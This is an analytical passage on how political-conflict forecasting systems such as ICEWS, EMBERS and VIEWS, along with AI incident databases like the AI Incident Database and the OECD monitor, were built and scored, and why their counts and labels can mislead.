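The study is limited evidence about ICEWS because its machine-coded data came from a different system, VRA, and were incomplete for nine countries. ICEWS also drew on many more stories than a sample of 22 events a month. But the expert-coded events failed too, so inaccurate software cannot fully explain the result. Tikuisis and colleagues suggest that the weeks before a crisis may differ too much between cases, with a lull before some and rapid escalation before others.

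### Did ICEWS miss the Arab Spring?

In February 2011, *Wired* magazine reported that US military and intelligence agencies had spent over $125 million in three years on computer models of unrest. Duck of Minerva's *Political Models vs. Current Events* (2011) quotes the magazine's complaint that nobody had come forward with a forecast of the upheaval then under way in Egypt. Predictive Heuristics correctly replies that ICEWS covered only Asia at the time. None of its 29 countries was in North Africa or the Middle East, so it made no forecast for Egypt.

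Wider coverage might not have helped. The worldwide model gave low probabilities to the wars in Libya and Syria. The uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt would probably have counted as domestic political crises, the category that O'Brien's models predicted poorly.

AFCEA's *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest*, an article from a military technology association, says that analysts using ICEWS forecast a possible domestic political crisis in Paraguay three months before its president's sudden impeachment in June 2012. The forecast would be more impressive if Paraguay was on a list of three countries than on a list of sixty, and the article does not make clear how long the list was. Lockheed Martin, the contractor that built the system, advertises six-month forecasts for 167 countries with accuracy above 90%, but the Carleton model also exceeded 90% accuracy while missing 37 of 38 crises.

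### From ICEWS to POLECAT

For years only the US government and a few academics could use the ICEWS data. A public version appeared in March 2015. In a post hosted by the NYU Center for Data Science, Schrodt guessed that the project had cost about as much as the National Science Foundation spent on all political science research in international relations and comparative politics over the same period.

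The ICEWS event data end in March 2023. From April, the Political Instability Task Force replaced them with POLECAT, a data set that uses a new coding scheme called PLOVER. PLOVER has 16 broad event types, such as PROTEST, COERCE and ASSAULT, and separate labels for how an event happened and in what context.

Halterman, Schrodt and colleagues (2023) explain in *Creating Custom Event Data Without Dictionaries* that they gave up dictionaries because a list of phrases handles context badly. For example, "rolled into town" means one thing after "an aid convoy" and another after "an armored column". POLECAT instead uses language models trained on examples that people have labelled. It reads passages of up to about 450 words at a time, which reduces the number of records from a single story, and estimates when an event happened rather than using the publication date.

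These are sensible improvements, but they break the time series. Events in the MOBILIZE category, such as a deployment of police, are rare in ICEWS and fairly frequent in POLECAT. Halterman and colleagues explain that the new model infers from a story about police dispersing a crowd that someone sent them there, whereas the old software recorded a deployment only if the story mentioned it. Anyone who joined the two series would find a surge in mobilisations in April 2023 even if the actual number had not changed.

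Event counts also depend on how high a story must score to be included. Halterman and colleagues found that their models labelled too many stories as events, so they publish only those that score above a high threshold. Moving that threshold would change the number of recorded protests everywhere at once.

The best remedy is to code the same period with both systems. By August 2023 Schrodt's colleagues had extended POLECAT back to 2018, which gives just over five years of overlap with ICEWS. An analyst can use those years to estimate how many POLECAT protests correspond to one ICEWS protest in each country. Going further back would mean paying for the news texts and spending about 16 hours processing each week of data. At that rate, the years from 1995 to 2017 would take more than two years of continuous computing. Schrodt also said in August 2023 that POLECAT still produced too many false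 positives and that its developers had not yet found the right balance between language models and older methods.

AI incident databases that use software to sort the news could have the same problem, though this is an inference from the political cases. Suppose a classifier finds 100 real incidents a month and 80% of the records it creates are correct, so it produces 125 records. If a new classifier finds the same 100 incidents but only half of its records are correct, it produces 200. Monthly records would rise by 60% even though the number of real incidents had not changed. Maintainers could measure the difference by running both classifiers on the same stories for a year. They would also need to follow a fixed group of publishers throughout, to tell whether incidents are increasing or more newspapers have joined the feed.

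## EMBERS and VIEWS, whose forecasts were scored after the event

Most of the results so far come from tests on old data, where researchers could fit their choices to outcomes they already knew. Forecasters who must submit dated forecasts before the outcome occurs can't do that, change the warning threshold afterwards, or leave out the forecasts that failed. A live test also covers the rest of the operation, including data feeds that break and software replaced midway through.

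IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran such a test on protests in Latin America. According to IARPA's *Open Source Indicators (OSI)*, the program ran from April 2012 to April 2015 and looked for early signs of unrest, election results and disease outbreaks in public data. IARPA names HRL Laboratories, Raytheon BBN and Virginia Tech as the lead contractors. According to IARPA's *OSI Overview Briefing*, the government gave the teams a list of the previous year's events at the start and a new list every month. The teams had to deliver warnings from the fifth month, and IARPA scored those warnings from the ninth.

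### How IARPA scored an EMBERS alert

Virginia Tech's system was EMBERS (Early Model Based Event Recognition using Surrogates). *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) reports that the system began sending alerts in November 2012 and sent about 40 a day for ten countries. It emailed each alert to IARPA automatically, which fixed the date of the forecast. Analysts at MITRE, a non-profit research contractor, read newspapers to compile the Gold Standard Report, a list of the protests that had happened. The EMBERS team had no part in this.

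EMBERS combined five models. One looked mostly for announcements, searching news, blogs and social media for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date. It excluded tweets with fewer than 20 retweets. Others counted protest-related words, tracked how topics spread on Twitter, or used exchange rates and ICEWS records. The simplest used only the Gold Standard Report and predicted that recent kinds of protest would recur.

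Each alert gave a date, a city, a type of protest and the group that would take part. Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, work through an alert that EMBERS sent on 3 March 2013:

| | Alert | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 10 March | 8 March | 1 − 2/7 = 0.71 |
| Place | Curitiba, Brazil | Matinhos, 84.5 km away | 1 − 84.5/300 = 0.72 |
| Type | Non-violent, about jobs and wages | Non-violent, about housing | 0.33 + 0 + 0.33 = 0.66 |
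| Group | Education | Education | 1 |
| Total | | | 3.09 out of 4 |

The date score falls to zero at an error of seven days, and the place score at an error of 300 km. The type score gives a third of a point each for correctly predicting that unrest would occur, the reason for it, and whether it would be violent.

The total depends partly on how location is scored, which a reader could easily overlook. Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe two other methods. If country, state and city each count for a third of the location score, this alert's total is about 3.03, because the state was right and the city wrong. If every alert for the right country starts with a location score of 0.33 and the rest depends on distance, the total is 3.17.

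The alert arrived five days before the protest, but its lead time was six days because IARPA measured to the first news report, which appeared on 9 March. An alert sent after a protest but before the first report would therefore have a positive lead time. Such an alert isn't a forecast, though it is useful to an analyst who wants to learn of the protest before the news reports it.

Scoring also required matching alerts to protests. An alert could match a protest if it came before the news report, named the right country and gave a date within seven days of the protest. A program then paired alerts with protests, one to one, to maximize the total score. Unmatched alerts lowered precision, and unmatched protests lowered recall.

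### EMBERS against its targets

The Discovery Analytics Center, the Virginia Tech group that led the work, says on its *Network Science* page that EMBERS won the tournament in March 2014. The page also credits EMBERS with forecasting the protests that followed the impeachment of Paraguay's president, which it dates to May 2012. EMBERS sent its first alert in November 2012, so this can't have been a live forecast, and anyone can catch the mistake because the alerts are dated.

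Muthiah and colleagues give the targets and results:

| | Month 12: target / result | Month 24: target / result | Month 36: target / result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time (days) | 1 / 3.89 | 3 / 7.54 | 7 / 9.76 |
| Quality score (out of 4) | 3.0 / 2.57 | 3.25 / 3.1 | 3.5 / 3.4 |
| Recall | 0.50 / 0.80 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Precision | 0.50 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.94 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| Probability score | 0.60 / 0.72 | 0.70 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.88 |

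EMBERS missed the quality target all three times and narrowly missed the final recall target, but met all the others. Lead time was the easiest target to meet, because organisers often announce large protests weeks ahead.

The jump in precision between months 12 and 24 came partly from a decision to send fewer alerts. A filter withheld alerts with low predicted scores, and recall fell from 80% to 65%. If each match pairs one alert with one event, the number of alerts per event equals recall divided by precision, which gives about 136 alerts per 100 protests for EMBERS in month 12 and 69 in month 24.

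EMBERS's precision of 87% is hardly comparable with the 7% of Goldstone and colleagues' model, because the ten countries EMBERS covered had hundreds of protests a month between them. If a country has 30 protests in a month, about 15 of them will fall within a week of the date in any alert. The useful comparison is with a baseline that uses only how often protests occur. Ramakrishnan and colleagues built one from the rates of the previous three months, and EMBERS's average quality score was about 0.4 points higher. The advantage grew to 1.0 when alerts also had to be within 300 km of the protest. In 2013 EMBERS produced almost twice as many alerts with a perfect score of 4 as the baseline did.

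In one month's results, two more elaborate models scored no higher on forecast quality than the model that used only past protests. That model averaged 3.0, compared with 2.97 for the Twitter model with the self-expanding vocabulary and 2.76 for the model that searched for announcements. Combining the models still raised recall because each found different protests.

The probability scores are also less impressive than they look. They equal one minus the Brier score, so higher is better. If EMBERS had given every alert in a month the same probability, equal to the share of that month's alerts that found a match, it would have scored 0.76, 0.94 and 0.89 in the three months, slightly more than it did each time. Nobody could have known those shares in advance, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues did find that alerts with higher probabilities matched more often. But a system with high precision could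 meet the program's target of 0.85 even if its probabilities didn't distinguish doubtful alerts from the rest.

### The protests that EMBERS missed

In June 2013 a rise in Brazilian bus fares from 3 to 3.20 reais set off the country's largest protests in years. EMBERS missed the start of the protests but tracked their growth well. About 68% of its alerts in that period came from the model that looked for announcements, which works once people have begun to organise.

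Muthiah and colleagues also tested EMBERS on 13 unusual bursts of protest, such as this one, and report that it forecast them consistently while the base-rate model could not. But the test counts every protest in the month, including those that broke out after the wave had begun. The result is therefore good evidence that EMBERS could forecast protests once a wave was under way, but weaker evidence that it could forecast the start of one.

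On 1 December 2014 Mexicans protested across the country over the disappearance of 43 students. EMBERS had forecast a nationwide event for that day but not which cities would have protests, so it badly underestimated the number of protests. Organisers had written the date as "#1DMx", which the software didn't recognise.

The third failure would probably not have appeared in a test on old data. In early 2015 the team replaced the tool that extracts dates from text. The new one didn't support Portuguese, so they translated its Spanish rules, but the translated rules didn't recognize phrases such as "catorze dias" (fourteen days). That March around a million Brazilians demonstrated against President Rousseff, and EMBERS missed the sudden rise in protests. The team fixed the rules with help from language experts.

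Roff (2020), in *Uncomfortable Ground Truths*, criticises another component that EMBERS borrowed, a list of English words used to judge the emotional tone of messages. Psychology students in Florida had rated the words in a classroom exercise, and the religious words are all Christian. The team translated the list into Spanish and Portuguese, and the system later expanded to the Middle East and North Africa. The scores for Latin America measure the whole system, so they limit how much the list can have harmed forecasts there, but they set no such limit for Egypt or Iraq.

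### VIEWS and its prediction contests

Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run VIEWS, which publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict. Its outcome data come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which counts these deaths worldwide. VIEWS has invited other teams to compete on the same data.

The first contest asked for changes in the number of deaths. Most models, including very sophisticated ones, did worse than a forecast of no change anywhere, according to *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*. The second contest, which the German foreign ministry funded, asked for the number of deaths. Thirteen teams entered 24 models. They could forecast for every country, for squares about 55 km wide in Africa and the Middle East, or both. Using data up to April 2024, they had to submit forecasts by 23 June for each month from July 2024 to June 2025.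 *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) describes one of the entries and stresses that this part of the contest was live.

Each team submitted between 15 and 1,000 possible death tolls for each place and month, which together described a range of outcomes. The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

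Here F(x) is the forecast probability that deaths will be x or fewer, y is the actual number, and 1(x ≥ y) equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. For a forecast of a single number, the score is the size of the error.

The province in the earlier example has a 95% chance of no deaths and a 5% chance of 1,000. For a forecast that states these probabilities, F(x) is 0.95 from 0 up to 1,000. The forecast scores 0.05² × 1,000 = 2.5 if nobody dies and 0.95² × 1,000 = 902.5 if 1,000 people die.

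| Forecast | Score if nobody dies | Score if 1,000 die | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of 0, 5% chance of 1,000 | 2.5 | 902.5 | 47.5 |
| Certainly 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Certainly 50 (the expected toll) | 50 | 950 | 95 |

The honest forecast scores best and the expected toll scores worst. But the honest forecast beats "certainly 0" by only 5%, even though it contains a warning and "certainly 0" doesn't. This is one reason a forecast of zero is so hard to beat when 87% of country-months, and 99% of observations for the small squares, have no deaths.

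The organisers published scores for several simple benchmarks, which they ran on 2018–2023. These are the results for countries:

| Year | Zero everywhere | Last known month repeated | Past 12 months as the range | Global record as the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24.1 | 20.2 | 14.5 | 23.6 |
| 2019 | 23.0 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 22.5 |
| 2020 | 32.0 | 23.7 | 21.3 | 31.4 |
| 2021 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 76.9 | 86.6 |
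| 2022 | 121.0 | 131.0 | 124.0 | 120.3 |
| 2023 | 53.5 | 679.0 | 50.4 | 52.7 |
| Average | 56.8 | 158.2 | 49.4 | 56.2 |

The best simple forecast in five of the six years was one based on a country's own past 12 months. In 2022, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made recent history a poor guide, and forecasting zero everywhere did better. On average, the 12-month forecast beat the zero forecast by 13%.

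A forecast can fail as badly when fighting ends as when it starts, which probably explains the benchmark's score of 679 in 2023. The new wars that the organisers say surprised it in 2021–2023 can't explain that score, because the benchmark forecast far too many deaths. The score for "zero everywhere" equals the average number of deaths, so about 54 people died per country-month that year. To be wrong by 679 on average, the benchmark must have forecast an average of at least 625. It repeated the October 2022 death tolls for all of 2023. The most likely source of the error is Ethiopia, where the war in Tigray was extremely deadly just before a peace agreement in November 2022.

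The choice of measure also changes how large the differences look. A secondary measure, the ignorance score, depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the range of deaths that occurred, such as 0, 1–2 or 3–5. The 12-month benchmark scored 0.65 and "zero everywhere" scored 1.59, which means they gave the correct range a geometric mean probability of 64% and 33% respectively. By this measure, forecasting from recent history is far better than assuming peace, because a few enormous wars no longer dominate the average.

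At the level of small squares, a forecast of zero everywhere had a CRPS of 0.45, the same as a benchmark that used the past year's data from each square and its neighbours.

The organisers planned to report the live results in a separate article after June 2025, and to give roughly equal weight to the live year and to the teams' forecasts for 2018–2023. The older years provide more data, but they aren't a live test, because everyone knew by June 2024 where the wars of those years had been. According to the organisers' summary, one entry's creators chose how much history to use for each country by minimising the CRPS "in the test set". If that means the 2018–2023 data, the entry's scores for those years overstate its accuracy.

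One or two wars could decide the ranking in the live year, because the average death toll in the table varies fivefold between years. The organisers also had to score the forecasts against provisional death counts, because the final ones weren't due in time.

### An audit of genocide forecasts

The Atrocity Forecasting Project, an academic group, published a list of the 15 countries, out of 142, most at risk of genocide or politicide in 2011–2015. *Genocide Forecasting*, by Goldsmith and Butcher, later compared the list with what happened. Both had worked on the forecasts, so this was a self-assessment, but they published enough detail for outsiders to redo it.

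The outcomes came from three records: warnings by the UN's special advisers on genocide and the responsibility to protect, cases that the organisation Genocide Watch classed as "extermination", and the Political Instability Task Force's list.

| Outcome record | Countries with an event | On the list of 15 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN warnings | 12 | 4 (33%) | 0.86 |
| Genocide Watch | 9 | 4 (44%) | 0.81 |
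| Task Force | 2 | 1 (50%) | 0.96 |

The UN row undercounts the project's successes because it omits Burundi. Another of Goldsmith and Butcher's tables shows that Burundi was on the list of 15 and received a UN warning in 2015. With Burundi included, the result is five of 13, or 38%. A random list of 15 countries would catch about 11%.

The AUC of 0.96 depends on two events, the Central African Republic in 2013 and Iraq in 2014. It also seems slightly too high. The Central African Republic ranked first, but Iraq ranked outside the top 15, so at least 14 countries without an event ranked above it, which limits the AUC to 0.95.

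A more serious problem is that all four of the Genocide Watch successes (Syria, Libya, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo) date from 2011. The project did not publish its list until August 2012, although the model used data only up to 2010. The list missed all three of the later Genocide Watch cases, in Iraq, Nigeria and South Sudan.

The forecast does better against the UN record. Nine countries received their first warning of the period in 2013 or later, and the list included three of them: the Central African Republic, Myanmar and Burundi. A random list would include at least three about 5% of the time. So the live part of the forecast probably has some skill, but the evidence is much weaker than the headline figures suggest. Goldsmith and Butcher reasonably point out that the Central African Republic was not an obvious choice. The International Crisis Group, which monitors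 conflicts, didn't signal serious concern about it until after a coup in 2013.

They also compared the project with annual lists by Barbara Harff and Ted Robert Gurr, who had both worked on the Task Force's data. Over three years, 18% of the project's entries and 15% of Harff and Gurr's received a UN warning in the year in question. The project had eight successes and Harff and Gurr had seven, a difference that Goldsmith and Butcher acknowledge is not statistically significant.

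Their next list, for 2016–2020, did not include Myanmar, which had ranked sixth on the first. In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of mass killing and expulsion against the Rohingya.

### Data leakage

The dates matter in the genocide audit because knowledge of the outcome may have influenced the forecast. Machine learning has a similar problem, called data leakage, which can go unnoticed. It occurs when a model is trained on information from the test data, or on information that no forecaster would have had at the time. The model then does well on the test but fails in use.

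Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also examined 12 papers on civil war and found leakage in four, which were the only four that claimed complex machine-learning models greatly outperformed logistic regression. Once Kapoor and Narayanan fixed the errors, the complex models were not meaningfully better than the decades-old logistic regression.

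One error concerned missing values. Countries at war often publish no statistics, so researchers fill the gaps with estimates. Suppose infant mortality is missing for many country-years. The software fills each gap with a typical value for similar cases, using the training and test data together, and treats cases as more similar if both had a civil war. War years might get 90 deaths per 1,000 births and peaceful years 30 (invented figures), so the estimates encode whether there was a war. A flexible model can learn that a value of exactly 90 means war, while a logistic regression benefits less because it has to fit a smooth curve. The flexible model's higher score then reflects this leak rather than better forecasting.

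Other leaks are simpler but also easy to miss. A predictor may be a proxy for the outcome, as Vreeland suspected factionalism was. A researcher may also split country-years at random between training and test data, so that a model trained on Syria in 2013 is tested on Syria in 2012.

Researchers can prevent many of these errors by splitting the data by date before they do anything else, and by filling gaps in the test data using only the training data. But they still have to anticipate every way that information from after the forecast date could leak into the model. A live forecast rules out all such leaks because that information doesn't exist yet.

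### Human and AI forecasters

IARPA ran a separate tournament for people forecasting political events without a statistical model. The Good Judgment Project won it by recruiting thousands of volunteers. Schrodt (2017) reports in *Technical Forecasting of Political Conflict* that about 90% of the forecasters did no better than random guessing, while a small group of "superforecasters" were right 80–85% of the time, year after year. Expertise in the subject added only about 2% to accuracy. Schrodt considers the superforecasters about as accurate as the Task Force and ICEWS models, but the comparison is loose because the questions and the measures were different. The superforecasters' figure is the share of answers they got right, and the models' figure is an AUC of about 0.8.

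AI systems have nearly caught up with professional forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (December 2026) describes a comparison that the forecasting platform Metaculus ran on questions from May to August 2026. A team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points. Live questions are particularly important for testing bots, because a language model's training data may include the outcomes of old events.

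### Are outcomes the scarce input?

If a bot can produce a respectable forecast for almost any clear question, the bottleneck may be writing clear questions and recording the answers. The programs in this section support that view a good deal. Muthiah and colleagues call the Gold Standard Report the part of EMBERS that needed the most human work. Roff points out that this list, compiled by MITRE, covered only the original countries and period, so nobody could test the expanded system in the same way. In 2016 two EMBERS researchers proposed an automated replacement, which did well on three months of protests. But Roff argues that it is no longer a gold standard, because it is prone to the same duplicates and false positives as ICEWS and GDELT. It could also make the same mistakes as the forecasting system it is supposed to check.

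The shortage is worse in genocide forecasting. Until mid-2017, the Task Force's public list stopped at 2014, which is partly why Goldsmith and Butcher turned to the UN and Genocide Watch. The three records together name 16 countries, and only Iraq appears in all three. Goldsmith and Butcher ask for more transparent and timely coding, and suggest a severity scale instead of a yes-or-no label.

Poor outcome records also limit how accurate a model can appear. Schrodt estimates that if a measure of outcomes is 80% reliable, no model's accuracy can exceed about 90%.

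VIEWS is the best evidence that good outcome records don't guarantee accurate forecasts. It has monthly death counts for every country going back decades, yet most of the models in its first contest were less accurate than a forecast of no change. Schrodt reports that different methods tend to converge on an AUC of about 0.8 for forecasts 6 to 24 months ahead, and that the beginnings and endings of conflict remain the hardest to predict. Good outcome records let forecasters see when they are failing, but can't provide warning signs that don't exist or that nobody has measured.

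For AI incidents, outcome data currently seem scarcer than forecasts, though this is an inference from the political cases. A regulator could ask ten bots how likely a particular hospital chatbot is to seriously injure a patient in the next three months and get answers within minutes. To score those answers, somebody would need to define what counts as a serious injury caused by the chatbot and check with the hospital three months later, even if no newspaper had reported anything.

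## The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor

A regulator who wants to score forecasts about hospital chatbots has no complete list of injuries to check them against. The closest substitutes are two public collections that depend mainly on press reports. Volunteers and editors compile the AI Incident Database by hand, while the OECD uses software to find and label news for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. When Mengesha and colleagues compared them in 2026, the database had 1,460 incidents and the monitor had 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards. Much of the difference in incidents comes from how each collection counts them.

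### How editors build the database

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. Most reports are news articles, though people also send court filings, academic papers and social media posts. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, so the database's coverage depends on what a fairly small group reads.

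Editors then decide whether an article describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the rules. A crash that produces forty articles should become one incident with forty reports. By May 2026 the database had 6,173 reports, about four per incident, its founder said in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a workshop of NIST, the US standards agency (McGregor, 2026).

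The editors describe their rules in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025). An incident is "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. An allegation is enough, so editors don't have to prove that the AI caused the harm, which they rarely could from press reports. If the harm has not yet happened or come to light, they file the report as an "issue", a category they plan to align with the OECD's hazards.

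Other researchers add classifications, which the database calls taxonomies. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm, which nobody can observe directly. Another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), records what a system was for, how it worked and why it failed, and marks each answer as known or potential. When the database had just over 750 incidents, the CSET taxonomy covered 214 of them and GMF covered 188. An analyst studying technical causes therefore had GMF classifications for about a quarter of the incidents, which might not have resembled the rest.

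### Unclear dates, repeated failures and missing victims

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues explain that the start of the incident is unclear because it is unclear when the faulty components came into use. The end is just as unclear, because many of the children went into foster care. The database lists the scandal as one incident, but an editor could justify listing a separate incident for every family.

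The choice of date can reverse a trend. When Abraham and colleagues dated self-driving incidents by when they happened, the monthly rate in one of their models rose by about 44% every three years. Counting by report date had given a declining trend. It had also given a much more erratic series, with a variance at least twelve times the mean instead of 1.2 times, probably because one serious crash can produce dozens of articles.

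Repeated failures can be hard to record separately. One entry covers a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Press reports often group such crashes and give too little detail for editors to tell them apart. The editors have proposed recording "variants", which share a cause, a system and a type of harm with a known incident. This would help with chatbots, since an error that affects one user in 100,000 will affect many people if the chatbot has millions of users.

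Some entries have no identifiable victim. In Incident 348, YouTube reportedly recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues include such cases because harm to society matters, but admit that they are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare. These cases are also hard to forecast, because there is no obvious unit in which the event began.

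Better reporting would solve only some of these problems. Paeth and colleagues note that even a developer may not know how a customer modified a system, and that the logs needed to explain a failure may no longer exist.

### What the OECD's software counts as a hazard

The OECD monitor starts with a commercial news service that groups articles about the same event. A language model then labels each group as an incident, a hazard or something else, such as background information. It also writes a summary and briefly explains its label, which lets outsiders see where the model made a mistake.

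The software processes news in a rolling four-day window, so an article that appears a week after the first reports may create a second entry for the same event. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries for 2025 that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained. The same process reduced the eight entries for 2024 to one.

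The hazard label is even looser. In June 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a plan by Malaysia's Home Ministry to use drones and predictive software to watch the country's maritime borders. The ministry had not yet deployed the system, and the entry reports no harm, malfunction or misuse. The monitor's software labelled the plan a hazard because it "could plausibly lead to improved surveillance and enforcement".

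The entry's explanation describes the system working as intended and doesn't identify how it could hurt anyone. Border surveillance can violate people's rights, and the entry lists human rights as a type of harm, but if this explanation is enough, almost any government plan to use AI would count as a hazard.

The Malaysian entry is fairly typical. Of the 20 most recent entries on the same page, eight were hazards, and for four of those the software's explanation mentioned a benefit as the plausible result. The other three were:

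- a camera system that helps lifeguards in German swimming pools notice when someone is drowning
- a South Korean city's map of fire, flood and landslide risks
- a Mexican student project to predict forest fires

None of the eight hazards was a near miss. A forecaster who used them as early signs of future incidents would mostly be counting announcements and warnings.

The OECD seems to have noticed the problem. By mid-July, an explanation on its site mentioned another label, "Beneficial Use", for systems that counter a harm without introducing a new one, although the label was rejected in that case. Adding the label is a sensible improvement, but if the software now applies it to lifeguard cameras, the number of new hazards recorded will fall without any change in the world. Software changes caused the same kind of break in machine-coded data on political news.

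Even the monitor's total is unstable. It was about 16,133 in late June 2026. In September, one copy of the OECD page, with its newest entry dated 14 September, showed about 17,629 entries, while another, with its newest entry dated 16 September, showed about 17,048. The OECD may have merged duplicates or removed mistakes, or the displayed total may be only a rough search count.

### One data leak under two sets of rules

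In 2023 Samsung engineers uploaded confidential documents and source code to ChatGPT. The table compares the OECD's entry for this leak with how an editor could code the same facts under the AI Incident Database's rules. The right-hand column is an illustration, not the database's own record.

| | OECD monitor's entry | Coding under the AI Incident Database's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 June 2026 | 2023, when the engineers uploaded the files |
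| Status | Incident | Incident: alleged harm to a company's property, involving an AI system |
| Type of harm | Economic, reputational and human rights | Probably intangible, because information left the company's control without visible damage |
| Technical failure | No field for this, though the entry gives the system's task as "content generation" | None evident, so the GMF taxonomy may not apply |
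| Later articles | May create new entries after four days | Additional reports on the same incident |

The leak counts as an incident under both sets of rules, but the two recorded dates are about three years apart. A forecaster who used the OECD's date would count a failure from ChatGPT's first year as a new event in 2026. An article's date is a poor substitute for the date of the harm, which an event list needs.

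### Yearly counts that keep changing

The AI Incident Database had 98 incidents for 2022, 149 for 2023 and 215 for 2024 when a hackathon team used it in 2025 to build a forecasting model. Stanford's AI Index, which uses the same database, gives 233 for 2024. Neither figure is final, because editors keep adding old incidents. For example, between February and April 2026 they added a manipulated video of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić from 2023 and three similar Croatian cases from 2024.

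Incident numbers show more clearly how fast the database is growing, because editors assign them in order as they add entries. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) gives the range for August to October 2025. Later roundups (Atherton, 2026; Atherton) cover two more quarters, and the gap between their ranges gives the range for the fourth.

| Three months ending | New incident numbers | Incidents added |
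|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 |
| January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 |
| April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 |
| July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 |

That makes 466 additions in a year. The numbering has since reached at least 1783, a case listed on the AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* page. But these figures measure the editors' output, which rises when they clear a backlog as well as when more incidents happen.

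### Do people and machines agree on the labels?

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify every incident in the AI Incident Database. This fills the gaps that human annotators left, if the labels are good. MIT says the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

The evidence for this comes from a small pilot described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on a final set of labels. The team compared the labels from eight language models with this set. For labels with a natural order, it measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

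The two reviewers reached a kappa of only 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. Several models matched or beat the human figure for severity, but four of the eight models had negative scores for the EU risk level, meaning they did worse than chance. After MIT revised the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human figures on all five taxonomies.

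Matching the human figure is easier than it sounds, because the team compared the reviewers with each other but compared the models with the reviewers' consensus. Suppose two reviewers agree on six incidents out of ten and settle the other four evenly, two in each reviewer's favour. Each reviewer then matches the consensus on eight. A model that matched it on seven would beat the human figure of six, despite being less accurate than either reviewer.

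The team also revised the instructions using the same ten incidents on which it reported the improvement, which is like tuning a model on its test data. MIT plans to hold back some incidents for testing in future. So far, the pilot shows that language models can produce plausible labels at low cost, but not that those labels are as reliable as an expert's. The experts also disagreed a good deal about severity.

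Users also need to check what a label measures. Abraham and colleagues wanted to weight self-driving incidents by severity and used a field that rates impact on national security. None of the incidents received the top rating, not even the crashes that killed people in 2016 and 2018. The ratings may be reasonable for national security, but they are a poor measure of how badly people were hurt.

### Why twice as many records may not mean twice the risk

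Even if every label were correct, the number of records would depend on three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × true rate × reporting rate

Exposure is how much people use the systems, the true rate is how often harm occurs per use, and the reporting rate is the share of harmful events that reach the database. With invented numbers:

| | Uses | Harmful events per million uses | Share recorded | Records |
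|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 million | 2 | 5% | 10 |
| Press attention doubles | 100 million | 2 | 10% | 20 |
| Risk doubles | 100 million | 4 | 5% | 20 |
| Use doubles | 200 million | 2 | 5% | 20 |
| Use quadruples and risk halves | 400 million | 1 | 5% | 20 |

Someone who sees only the last column cannot tell these changes apart. In the final row each use has become twice as safe, yet the database has twice as many records. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the three factors always appear multiplied together.

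Mengesha and colleagues, for example, estimate that US chatbot conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They estimate that conversations in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Total harm therefore grew about 1.7-fold, even though the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%.

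Matching records in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold over the same period, from two to twelve. Exposure tripled and the true rate fell to 0.56 of its earlier level, so the reporting rate must have risen about 3.6-fold. This inference from these figures is very rough because it starts from only two records, but it suggests that growing attention, more than growing use, drove the rise in records while the chatbots were becoming safer.

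The estimates of harm are also uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues applied data about ChatGPT to every chatbot. The failure rates come from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations, so the 60% rate is probably too high for ordinary ones. Allowing for some of this uncertainty, they estimated a 59% chance that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% chance that both rose. In the remaining cases, the trends were too weak to classify.

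Press attention can rise even as danger falls. Cruise suspended its robotaxi service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and its collisions in California's official records dropped almost to zero. Abraham and colleagues found that self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database still rose slightly over the next six months, because press coverage had surged. The rise was not statistically significant, but incidents should have fallen if the database tracked danger.

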